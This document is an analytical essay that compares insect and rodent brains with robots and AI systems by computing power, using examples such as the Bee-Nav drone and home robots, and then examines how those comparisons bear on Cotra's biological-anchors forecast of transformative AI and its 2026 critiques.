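With its sensors and computers on board, the robot hovered for ten seconds and flew between two points 30 centimeters apart, straying about two centimeters from its target. *This featherweight, flying robot carries its own sensors and computers* (Zewe, 2026), MIT's announcement, also describes a flight past obstacles that ended on a sunflower. In that flight, a desktop computer did the calculations and a person steered with a joystick, though the robot avoided one obstacle on its own by rising when its laser detected something below. The robot also drew its power through a wire. A fly does its own calculations and steering, carries its own energy, and finds flowers without help.

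The best evidence on navigation comes from Delft University of Technology. Ou, Hagenaars and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient robot navigation inspired by honeybee learning flights*, gave a small drone a version of the bee's method, which they call Bee-Nav:

1. The drone makes a short learning flight around its starting point, taking panoramic pictures. It keeps track of the way home by adding up the distances and directions it has flown, a method called path integration.
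2. A small neural network learns to turn each picture into a direction and distance home.
3. The drone flies far away and returns in a straight line by path integration, whose errors grow with distance.
4. Once it is back among familiar views, the network corrects the error.

In simulations with the real drone's level of error, the network only had to learn less than 4 percent of the flight area for 99 percent of return flights to end within the learned part. A coarse estimate for honeybees is 3.4 percent, so the drone keeps track of its position about as well as a bee.

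The drone carries a Raspberry Pi 4, a hobbyist's computer that does roughly 1e10 FLOP/s, or 10,000 MIPS. That matches the brain of a lizard or a guppy by Moravec's estimate, and the brain of a bee by Carlsmith's central estimate. The networks take up only 3.4 or 42 kilobytes, and Ou and colleagues think they could run on a microcontroller.

The drone got within half a meter of home on every flight of 30 to 110 meters. On flights of 200 to 600 meters it succeeded 70 percent of the time, 80 percent in light wind and 50 percent in strong wind, but these percentages come from only about nine flights. Wind tilted the camera, and the sun's glare caused errors in the network's output. The largest site had no landmarks nearby, so the researchers had to put objects on the ground there. They trained the networks for the outdoor flights on a laptop, whereas bees learn with their own brains and fly several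 kilometers from the hive.

The referees were impressed but cautious. Their reports, published as *Peer Review File* (2026), include the objection that the method will fail in many kinds of surroundings, such as places where everything looks alike. One referee thought widespread use was still a long way off, and added that few autonomous robots of any size have come into lasting, widespread use in recent decades, apart from warehouse robots and possibly robotaxis. Bee-Nav still supports the sufficiency claim for one of the bee's hardest skills, because a computer rated about as powerful as a bee's brain performed it without using its full capacity. But it was less reliable than a bee, and it came many years after such computers became cheap.

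### Opteran's kilobyte

Opteran, a British company, sells navigation software based on insect brains. James Marshall, who led the Sheffield study of how bees scan patterns, co-founded the company. In *Why honeybees may be the key to better robots and drones*, Kahn (2022) reports the company's claim that its system navigates with 1 kilobyte of memory, while ordinary mapping software needs 5 to 250 megabytes for each square meter.

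Part of this claim is plausible. *Visual route following for tiny autonomous robots* (Van Dijk, De Wagter and de Croon, 2024) describes a 56-gram drone that retraces routes of up to 100 meters using less than 20 bytes per meter, or under 2 kilobytes for the whole route. But that drone makes no map and can only return to where it started, as TU Delft MAVLab's *Ant insights lead to robot navigation breakthrough* acknowledges. Opteran's ratio therefore compares different tasks, since a kilobyte is enough to lead a robot home but the megabyte records a room to the centimeter. Memory for places is also only part of the computing resources needed. According to The Robot Report, Opteran's system runs on a small ARM processor, and chips of that class do 10,000 MIPS or more, which again matches a lizard on Moravec's scale.

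There is little independent evidence of how well Opteran's system works. Digital Trends' *How A.I. bumblebee brains could usher in a new era for navigation* describes a company trial in which a drone of under 250 grams flew itself using fewer than 10,000 pixels from one camera. The German robot maker SAFELOG showed a warehouse robot with the software at a trade fair and, according to Expo21XX, expected to put it into its first transport robots in 2025. Opteran (2025) also publicized tests by the European Space Agency. These reports show that a customer and a space agency have taken the system seriously, but not how often a robot gets lost. Marshall told Digital Trends that the company judges its system by behavior and does not insist that it works the way a bee's brain does. Judging it by that standard requires published success rates in places the company's engineers did not choose.

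### Machines with a rodent's computing power

Racing drones have the most convincing record among machines with rodent-scale computers. In 2023 a University of Zurich team raced its drone Swift against three human champions, and it won 15 of 25 races using only the sensors and computer on board. In April 2025 a drone from the Delft laboratory that built Bee-Nav beat human champions at a competition in Abu Dhabi. These drones carried processors of about 1e12 to 2e12 FLOP/s, which is close to the central estimate for a mouse and between a mouse and a monkey on Moravec's scale. But their programmers knew where the gates stood, and Swift had practiced its course in simulation, advantages that a mouse crossing an unfamiliar barn doesn't have.

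In 2022, researchers at ETH Zurich reported that ANYmal, a four-legged robot with a similar amount of computing power, had finished an hour-long hike in the Alps in the time recommended for people. A person steered the robot, and its program chose where to put each foot.

Homes are harder, because every kitchen is different. In 2024 a team led by New York University trained robots to do five small jobs, such as opening a drawer or picking up a paper bag, and reported an average success rate of 90 percent in rooms the robots had never been in. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in their training data, and said that they often made mistakes. The program behind such a robot has about 3 billion parameters. If three camera images become 800 fragments of input, each decision costs:

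3e9 × 2 × 800 ≈ 5e12 FLOP

At one decision a second, that is three times the mouse's central estimate, and equal to Moravec's rating for a monkey.

A 90 percent success rate is remarkable in research but far too low for a product. A home robot that does 20 small jobs a day does about 3,600 in six months. To fail no more than once in that time, as Moravec's customers demanded, it would have to succeed 99.97 percent of the time.

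| Machine | Computing | Nearest animal on Moravec's 1999 scale | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seegrid tugger (2008) | 5,000 MIPS | Lizard | Repeat a taught route | Over 2,000 vehicles at work by 2024 (company figure) |
| MIT flapping robot (2026) | At most 40 MIPS used | Insect | Hover and fly between points | Ten seconds, on outside power |
| Bee-Nav drone (2026) | About 10,000 MIPS | Lizard | Return home | All flights up to 110 m, 70% of those over 200 m |
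| Swift racing drone (2023) | About 1 million MIPS | Between mouse and monkey | Race on a known course | 15 wins in 25 races |
| Home robot (2025) | About 5 million MIPS | Monkey | Tidy unfamiliar homes | Frequent mistakes |

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued for years that no machine has a cat's or even a rat's everyday grasp of the physical world. Digital Trends similarly notes that the largest neural networks have more artificial neurons than a bee has real ones but are not as generally intelligent as a frog. The home robots are the newest evidence against LeCun's claim, because they do several chores in places they have never been. They weaken the claim but don't overturn it, because a rat in a strange house can find food, avoid the cat, squeeze through gaps and build a nest, and keep doing so for months without a technician.

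### Is it the computer, the program or the body?

A robot can do an animal's job badly for reasons that have nothing to do with its computer. *Why can animals outrun robots?* (Burden, 2024) describes a review by Burden and four colleagues that compared the power supply, frame, muscles or motors, sensing and control of animals and running robots. Animals have better range, agility and robustness. But according to the abstract quoted in Robophilosophy's *Why Animals Can (Still) Outrun Robots*, most of the engineered parts perform as well as the biological ones or better, and the animals' advantage comes from how well their parts work together.

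Burden writes that a body running on food could go nearly a hundred times as far as one running on batteries, although the advantage disappears if the robot can stop and recharge. Animals also have touch and force sensors throughout their bodies. Burden thinks this helps but doubts it is decisive, because engineers could not build a runner as good as an animal even if they knew everything about its body and the ground.

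For the smallest fliers, power is clearly the obstacle. The MIT robot's artificial muscles use 94 percent of its power, so a computer that used no electricity at all would save only 6 percent. A gram of good lithium battery stores about 720 joules. At the robot's 2.16 watts, that would last:

720 ÷ 2.16 ≈ 330 seconds

Five and a half minutes is an upper limit, because carrying the battery would take extra power. Hsiao and colleagues estimate that batteries and power electronics would add 1 to 1.5 grams, roughly doubling the robot's weight. A robot like this would fail to forage like a bee, however good its program.

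Some researchers use live insects instead of building robots to match them. *Cyborg Cockroaches Learn to Navigate* (gHale, 2026) describes a system being developed by Osaka and Diponegoro universities that steers live cockroaches with electronics and lets them climb over obstacles instead of going around. Hsiao and colleagues write that rescuers used cockroaches carrying infrared cameras after the 2025 earthquake in Myanmar. This suggests that engineers cannot yet build a robot that moves as well as a cockroach, but it doesn't show whether the robot's body or its computer is the limit, because the cockroach's own nervous system still moves its legs.

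Remote control is a better way to tell whether a robot is limited by its body or its program. If a person can do a chore through a robot's cameras and arms, the robot's body is good enough for that chore, but it lacks the program. A person chose the MIT robot's path to its sunflower, and Hsiao and colleagues estimate that a program making the same choices would have to update only once or twice a second. Household robots can do a wider range of tasks under human control. In 2024 a person cooked a three-course meal by operating Stanford's Mobile ALOHA, a pair of robot arms on wheels. This supports Moravec's 1999 view that mechanical bodies were not holding robots back. However, a person's brain is far more powerful than a lizard's, so remote control cannot show how much computing the missing program would need.

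Burden gives an extreme example of how little computing an animal might need. A parasitic wasp destroys all but about 400 of its roughly 7,400 neurons before it becomes an adult, yet it can still fly and find its hosts. At Carlsmith's central estimate of 10,000 FLOP/s per neuron, and leaving out the synapses, the remaining neurons need about 4 MIPS, which an ordinary computer could supply by the early 1990s. Burden concludes that robots could do much more with much less computing, given the right bodies and the knowledge of how to use them.

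Weak demand also explains some of the gap. In 2008 Moravec counted only 10,000 commercial mobile robots in use worldwide, and their makers were struggling even when the machines worked, because customers had to call in an expert whenever a route changed. So the fact that a robot wasn't on sale in 2010 doesn't prove that nobody could have built it. But millions of people would have bought an affordable robot that vacuumed, dusted and took out the garbage, and people could already do such chores by controlling robot arms, so the lack of robots that match lizards is mostly due to software. A lack of computing power better explains why no robot matches a mouse. Home robots already run programs that use several times the central estimate of the mouse brain's computing power, but the highest estimate, 1.2e14 FLOP/s, is still more than twenty times what those programs use.

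## What the mismatches do to forecasts based on brain compute

On single tasks, machines have matched animals with far less computing power than the usual estimates assign to the animals' brains, but most of the matches came many years after that much computing power became cheap. The first fact suggests that human-level AI could arrive earlier than a forecast based on brain compute would put it, because a human-level program might run on a fraction of a human brain's FLOP/s. The second suggests that it could arrive later, because a good program might not exist until decades after the hardware is cheap. How far either fact should move a forecast depends on how the forecaster uses brain compute. Ajeya Cotra, who made the most influential forecast of this kind, used it to estimate the cost of training.

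### Cotra's model

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimates how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020, and then when a developer could afford it. ("TAI" is short for transformative AI.) For a model built like the neural networks of 2020, the training compute is a product:

training FLOP = F × H × 1,700 × P^0.8

- F is the number of operations the model does per "subjective second", the time in which it handles as much material as a person handles in one second.
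- H is the horizon length, the number of subjective seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a small change made the model better or worse. It might be a second for predicting the next word and years for learning to do research.
- P is the number of parameters. The last part of the formula, 1,700 × P^0.8, is the number of training examples, each one horizon long.

Cotra set F at 1e16, ten times her central estimate for the human brain. She divided that by about 30, a ratio typical of existing networks, to get 3e14 parameters. With a horizon of nine hours, or 32,000 seconds, the formula gives:

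1e16 × 32,000 × 1,700 × (3e14)^0.8 ≈ 2e35 FLOP

She used a range for each input instead of a single value, and her median for horizons of this kind is somewhat lower, at 3e34. Horizon length was her biggest uncertainty, so she split it into three cases and added three anchors that use biology differently.

| Anchor | What it takes from biology | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
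| Lifetime | The operations a human brain does by age 32, with a large upward adjustment | 1e28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | The brain's speed, with feedback within seconds or minutes | 1e31 | 20% |
| Genome | The brain's speed, with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3e33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | The brain's speed, with feedback within hours or days | 3e34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | The brain's speed, with feedback after months or years | 1e38 | 15% |
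| Evolution | The operations of all nervous systems since the first neurons | 1e41 | 10% |

The remaining 10 percent covers the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low. A summary by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, swaps the weights of the short and long horizons; the table uses Cotra's weights. The middle of the weighted range is near 3e34 FLOP, about 300 billion times the 1e23 FLOP used to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft. AlphaStar's was the largest training run of 2019.

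To find out when anyone could afford this, Cotra projected three trends. According to Epoch AI's summary, she assumed that better algorithms would double what a given amount of computation can achieve every two to three years and that computing prices would halve every two and a half years. Spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1 percent of the largest country's GDP. The product of the three trends is the growth in effective compute, meaning the computing a developer can buy multiplied by how efficiently the methods use it:

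1.32 (algorithms) × 1.32 (prices) × 1.41 (spending) ≈ 2.46 times a year

The result was an 8 percent chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47 percent before 2050 and 78 percent before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid false precision. In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) recalled that this had been close to her overall view at the time, but she had since moved her median to 2040.

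### Where the animals enter

Cotra needed to estimate how much worse the machines of 2020 were than brains at turning computation into ability. Part of her evidence came from her adviser Paul Christiano's comparison of human technologies with their natural counterparts. The human technologies tend to be 10 to 1,000 times worse in the energy they consume and 1,000 to 100,000 times worse in the cost of making them. She likened running a model to consuming energy and training it to manufacturing.

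David Schneider-Joseph objected to this step in a comment that Scott Alexander reprinted on his blog Astral Codex Ten, in *Open Thread 422* (2026). He puts Cotra's estimate at about 2.5 powers of ten worse than the brain, give or take one, which is a larger gap than the single power of ten she used in setting F at 1e16. The reference points he lists are dialysis machines, which are less efficient than kidneys, solar panels, which are more efficient than leaves, and the energy efficiency of the V100 graphics processor. He says that most of these have little to do with the state of machine learning in 2020, and that someone who used them 20 years earlier or later would have reached nearly the same number.

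The objection is serious because Cotra counts algorithmic progress from 2020. If her adjustment doesn't describe the algorithms of any particular year, nobody knows which year to count from. At her rate of progress, a starting point that is off by 20 years changes the required computation about 250-fold, which moves the forecast by six years. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the same mistake changes the requirement by a factor of more than 3 billion and moves the forecast by nine years, even though effective compute would grow much faster.

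A comparison between an animal and a particular program avoids this problem, because the program has a date. Cotra made one such comparison, between bees and computer vision programs, and Shor checked it with a classifier from 2019. A sound version of the adjustment would use more studies like Shor's and fewer comparisons involving solar panels.

Cotra also used animals to explain why certain abilities were missing in 2020. No model could pick up an unfamiliar video game in about an hour, as a person can. She guessed that this would take a model larger than a bee's brain but smaller than a mouse's, with at least 3e9 parameters and 1e11 FLOP per subjective second. Training it would cost:

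1e11 × 3,600 × 1,700 × (3e9)^0.8 ≈ 2e25 FLOP

(Cotra's text prints 1e11 instead of 3e9 in the last term, but her answer fits 3e9.) At 1e17 FLOP per dollar, that comes to $200 million, far more than anyone would pay for a program that learns games, so the absence of such a program did not count against her framework. It did count against the genome anchor, because a mouse's genome is about as large as a human's. If training needed only one example per byte of genome, the run would have cost less than $3 million, and someone would probably have tried it and succeeded.

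This reasoning is careful, but it shows how easily the framework can explain a missing ability by saying that the model was too small or the horizon too short. Developers have since trained single models with about 2e25 FLOP, but mostly to predict text, so nobody has tested the video-game estimate as Cotra stated it.

Her broadest claim about animals was that the best models of 2020 should be substantially less capable than mice and only somewhat more capable than bees. She thought this was "not obviously inconsistent" with what people observed.

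### From an efficiency ratio to a number of years

An efficiency ratio changes a forecast by changing how much effective compute a developer has to wait for:

shift in years = log(ratio) / log(yearly growth in effective compute)

If machines need a thousandth of the computation that a forecaster assumed, and effective compute grows 3.6 times a year, the forecast date comes log(1,000) / log(3.6) = 5.4 years earlier. If effective compute grows 10.7 times a year, the date comes 2.9 years earlier. The table applies this formula to several ratios from the animal comparisons, and its middle column uses the growth rate in Cotra's model.

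| Comparison | Efficiency ratio | Years at 2.46× | Years at 3.6× | Years at 10.7× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model on text versions of rodent tests | about 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rohin Shah's guess for a transformative model | 20 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Bee and the more accurate image classifier | 40 | 4.1 | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| Bee and classifier, as Shor calculated it | 1,000 | 7.7 | 5.4 | 2.9 |
| Mouse and the winning foraging agent | 22,000 | 11.1 | 7.8 | 4.2 |

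When Shor put the thousandfold ratio into Cotra's model and left everything else alone, the median moved from 2050 to 2035. Shor advised moving only to about 2045, because the ratio was so uncertain. Fifteen years is twice what the table gives for Cotra's growth rate, and the reason is that model size enters her formula twice. A smaller F means fewer operations per example, but it also means fewer parameters, and a model with fewer parameters needs fewer examples. Dividing F and P by 1,000 divides the training compute by:

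1,000 × 1,000^0.8 ≈ 250,000

That is 5.4 powers of ten, or 14 years at a factor of 2.46 a year. Cotra's rule of thumb, that training compute rises by two powers of ten for each power of ten in the compute needed to run a model, gives 15 years.

The close agreement is partly luck. Cotra had already assumed that a transformative model needs ten times the brain's FLOP/s, so lowering the requirement to a thousandth of the brain's figure is a change of four powers of ten, or 18 to 20 years by the same arithmetic. Other parts of her model reduce the shift. She ruled out any training compute below 1e23 FLOP and lowered the probability of everything up to 1e27, reasoning that some company would already have succeeded. She also estimated the lifetime and evolution anchors without choosing a model size. Shah's guess of 20 gives a shift of six or seven years by the same method, roughly consistent with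 the date of 2045 "or so" that he named.

The animals' advantage in learning from few trials does not cancel this shift. Cotra based the number of training examples on past neural networks, so it already reflects how much data they need. Raising it again to account for the animals' advantage would count the same difference twice.

None of the ratios above 1 comes from a machine with an animal's range of abilities. The language model is the most general system in the table, so its ratio is the most relevant to a model that is supposed to do most of what people do. It also moves the forecast date least. Replacing Cotra's assumed tenfold penalty with a ratio of 1 would bring her median forward by about five years. That figure depends on one benchmark and on a model that scored below the rodents, so it is hardly more reliable than Shor's.

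### The post-mortem of 2026

In February 2026 Alexander asked in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* why Cotra's date now looked about twenty years too late. He credits her with predicting that AI would improve mainly through more computation and that progress would be smooth enough to measure. He attributes the error mostly to her assumption that algorithms improve by about 30 percent a year, when the actual figure was about 200 percent, which means they tripled in efficiency each year.

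Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model. Her main source, a study of image classifiers by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, the classifier that started the deep-learning boom in 2012, halved every 16 months from 2012 to 2019. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can't optimize for it directly, as they can for a simple benchmark. Alexander gives a reason to assume faster progress. Later research found that measured progress can be ten times faster on hard tasks at the frontier than on easy ones, where researchers have already found most of the improvements.

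Using the 68 percent unchanged would not have corrected the forecast. Even the fastest rate Cotra considered, a halving every 13 months, is a gain of 90 percent a year, while a threefold gain in a year means a halving every seven and a half months.

The growth figures in the post come from a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared a related model by Tom Davidson with data from Epoch AI. Davidson added the possibility that AI speeds up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. With Epoch AI's numbers, Crox got 2030. Training compute grew by a factor of 3.6 a year and its efficiency by a factor of 3.0, which multiply to the post's 10.7, allowing for rounding.

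The number 3.6 also appears in Alexander's post with another meaning, as the total yearly improvement that Cotra and Davidson had expected. It can hardly be the growth behind a median of 2050. Alexander says that the forecast had about twelve powers of ten to cross, and the waiting time from 2020 follows from that:

- at 2.46 times a year, 12 / 0.391 ≈ 31 years, or 2051
- at 3.6 times a year, 12 / 0.556 ≈ 22 years, or 2042
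- at 10.7 times a year, 12 / 1.029 ≈ 12 years, or 2032

The trends that Epoch AI lists for the years after 2025 reproduce Cotra's date, but yearly growth of 3.6 times does not. She expected a faster build-up before 2025, so the 3.6 figure may describe those early years. Correcting algorithmic progress alone raises yearly growth from 2.46 times to about 5.6 times and gives a date of 2036. Algorithmic progress accounts for about three quarters of the error, which supports Alexander's main conclusion. Faster growth in spending and longer training runs account for most of the rest.

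The corrected date is also evidence about the bee ratio. If a thousandfold saving applied to transformative AI, and shrank the training examples along with the model, it would move the corrected date from 2030 to 2024 or 2025. Those years passed without transformative AI, so the full saving probably doesn't carry over from sorting small pictures to the hardest human work. Shor's critics said the same in 2021, for other reasons.

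### One bad input or a bad method

Alexander concludes that the method was sound. He points out that the extreme anchors cancel out and that the model gives almost the same date with only the medium-horizon anchor. Cotra's weights support this, since without the lifetime and evolution anchors the middle of the distribution still falls among the medium horizons, slightly lower than before.

Three days later, a critic on the forum LessWrong answered that the cancellation is no comfort. Rough estimates work, in the critic's account, when every factor is roughly right. If someone multiplies five independent guesses that are each off by a factor of two, the errors partly offset each other, and the product is typically off by a factor of five. One factor that has nothing to do with the answer can ruin the result. The critic's example is the evolution anchor, in which nearly all the computation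 belongs to tiny worms:

1e21 animals × 1e4 FLOP/s × 1e16 seconds = 1e41 FLOP

The number of worms alive at any time has no clear connection with how human intelligence evolved. The critic argues that averaging such a number with better ones is like making an economic growth forecast that ranges from the end of the world to help from generous aliens. Readers would stop trusting the forecast's middle estimates too.

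The evolution anchor barely affects Cotra's median, but it does affect the chance of very late dates. Its inclusion also gives some indication of how much scrutiny an anchor needed before she used it. Cotra admitted that she had spent the least time on this anchor, and she gave a reason to think it far too high. By its count, AlphaStar's whole training run used less compute than one second of evolution, so AlphaStar should be no more capable than the first jellyfish-like animals.

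The critic and Alexander also disagree about whether AI development has changed in kind. Since 2024, developers have gained a great deal by letting models compute for longer on each problem. The critic argues that a projection of training compute misses this sort of shift. GPT-5 used at most about ten times the training compute of GPT-4, whereas each earlier version had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Alexander thinks the change is real but too small to matter next to twelve powers of ten. Another participant in the discussion offered a better defense, arguing that extra computation at run time gave developers roughly two years of progress almost for free but soon costs more than hiring a person.

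This change matters more for comparisons with brains than Alexander allows. The comparison of GPT-3 with a mouse assumed that GPT-3 writes at the pace of speech. No fixed pace suits a model that works through thousands of words before it answers, because the compute it uses on a hard problem depends on how long its operator lets it work. Counting its parameters instead leaves out much of what makes the model capable.

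Other readers noticed the weak input early. The anonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued that the elaborate model depended on one or two numbers, mainly the continued fall in computing prices, and noted in passing that the forecast of algorithmic progress relied on a single paper. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organization Apollo Research thought Cotra was overconfident because she entered prices and algorithmic progress as single values instead of ranges. He estimated in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* that transformative AI would most likely arrive between 2025 and 2040.

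### Does brain compute say when?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety, thinks that even a correct figure for brain compute doesn't help predict when AI will arrive. In a fictional dialogue in 2021, he pointed out that the brain also runs on about 20 watts, and nobody expects human-level AI to appear in the year that computers can draw 20 watts. How much of a resource the brain uses depends on its design, so a machine with a different design will need a different amount, and no amount is enough until someone finds a design that works. He expected new methods to overtake any projection based on current ones.

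His cautionary example is Moravec. As Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022) retells it, Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive by 2010, and he was almost exactly right about the growth of computing power but wrong about AI. Other readers of Moravec's 1988 book dispute this account. Moravec expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach human-level speed before 2010 and a $1,000 computer to do so by 2030, and he put human equivalence about 40 years away, around 2028.

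Insects and rodents are better evidence for Yudkowsky, because computers have already become as powerful as their brains. The table compares the years when computers became as powerful as each brain with the years when a machine matched the animal, or the person, at one skill. It uses the central estimates and a single processor of the kind AI researchers used. The human date assumes that processors kept improving after 2020 as they had since 2008.

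| Skill | Processor reached the brain's rating | Machine matched the skill | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pictures (bee) | 2005 | by 2019 | up to 14 years |
| Flying home over a short distance (bee) | 2005 | 2026 | 21 years |
| Finding a target in a virtual landscape (mouse) | 2013 | 2025 | 12 years |
| Winning at chess (human) | about 2024 | 1997 | 27 years early |
| Proving major theorems (human) | about 2024 | 2026 | 2 years |

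If brain compute determined when computers matched animals, the waits would be roughly equal, but they range from 21 years late to 27 years early. Apart from chess, computers reached the brain compute ratings over about 19 years, but the matches all fall within seven. Something that became available to all these projects in the late 2010s and 2020s seems to have mattered more than brain size. The most likely candidate is general methods for training neural networks, along with computing cheap enough for researchers to develop them by trial and error.

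The table has only five rows, and some matches could have come earlier if researchers had become interested in those skills sooner. It is still strong evidence against the simplest form of the pacing claim, in which a machine's running compute determines the date. Moravec's forecasts took that form, but Cotra dated transformative AI by the cost of training, an approach that has held up well for large models.

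In Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard of the method but still finds it useful for setting limits on when transformative AI will arrive. If training a brain-sized model by brute force would work, then transformative AI should arrive by the time brute force is affordable, and cleverer methods can only bring the date forward. Yudkowsky's expectation of earlier dates is consistent with that bound. He reasoned that if existing methods would succeed only in the 2050s, researchers would find better ones before then. Alexander grants that this was basically right, although the existing methods succeeded first.

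A commenter on *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra's announcement of her report, makes a related defense, arguing that someone who thinks the bottleneck is data rather than computation can still use her model by raising the training requirement and replacing the trend in algorithms with a trend in data gathering. That is true, but the forecast then comes from the new trend, and the brain estimate has almost no effect on it.

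Karnofsky and Shor also argue that the record of animals and machines supports the framework. Karnofsky calls the framework "fully consistent" with AI systems up to 2021, and notes that the most impressive honeybee abilities Shor could find looked feasible for machines. This test is lenient, but the framework could have failed it. If sorting pictures like a bee had taken a million times the compute estimated for a bee's brain, brains would evidently do something that the estimates miss, and Karnofsky's upper bound would be worthless. Every narrow comparison so far has been consistent with the bound. The bound is still untested for broad competence, because no machine has a mouse's range of abilities.

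### Insect, rodent, human

Moravec and Cotra both expected abilities to arrive roughly in the order of brain size, Moravec in robots and Cotra in large models.

In 2026 AI systems proved major theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, while robots still struggled to tidy an unfamiliar kitchen reliably. A forecaster who waited for AI to match a mouse before expecting it to do advanced mathematics would not have predicted these proofs.

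There were signs of this mismatch by 2021. Karnofsky, who had placed GPT-3 just below a mouse in size, thought its writing was close to that of a person who spends no more than a second of thought on each word. He presented this as support for the framework. It does fit the idea that larger models can handle tasks that take longer thought. But it doesn't fit the idea that models match one animal after another as they grow, because GPT-3 could do part of what people do without being able to do most of what mice do.

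Moravec had noticed that computers find adult reasoning easier than a toddler's perception and movement, which is now called Moravec's paradox. His explanation was that evolution has refined animals' sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and people may do it inefficiently. This implies that artificial mathematicians should come early, which seems to conflict with Moravec's schedule, where reasoning came last. But he may have meant reasoning about the physical world by a robot that could already see and move, which is harder than proving theorems.

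Cotra also wrote in a footnote that she expected a mouse-sized model trained to learn new tasks to be much better than a mouse at learning and worse at everything a mouse does to survive. If she is right, a model's size limits how much it can learn, and what it learns depends on its training. Language models were trained on an enormous quantity of text, with feedback on every word. Robots have far less recorded experience to learn from, and they collect more of it slowly, in real kitchens. Her estimates assumed that developers have the data and training environments they need, which was nearly true for text.

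One argument from animals still favors her larger anchors. If long-term planning needed only a small brain, bees and mice would probably have evolved it, because an animal that can plan for months has an obvious advantage. Their lack of it suggests that such planning takes a lot of computation. The argument is weaker for short-lived animals. A summer bee that lives six weeks has little use for a plan for next year, and a mouse, which is usually killed by a predator within months, has only slightly more. Apart from humans, the animals that plan furthest ahead, such as apes and some crows, have larger brains than mice or bees, which supports the argument, but they also live much longer.

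The change in order affects forecasts differently depending on the route to transformative AI. Cotra described two routes, in which AI might either replace workers across much of the economy or speed up research so much that new technologies transform the economy within a few years. Replacing most workers would require physical competence, since builders, nurses and cleaners work with their hands in places that aren't arranged for machines. A robot that could do what a rat does in a strange house would be a milestone on that route, and its absence is a reason to expect a longer wait. Research in mathematics or software needs no physical skill, so the lack of such a robot is almost no evidence about when machines will do it. Laboratory science lies between the two, because someone still has to run the experiments.
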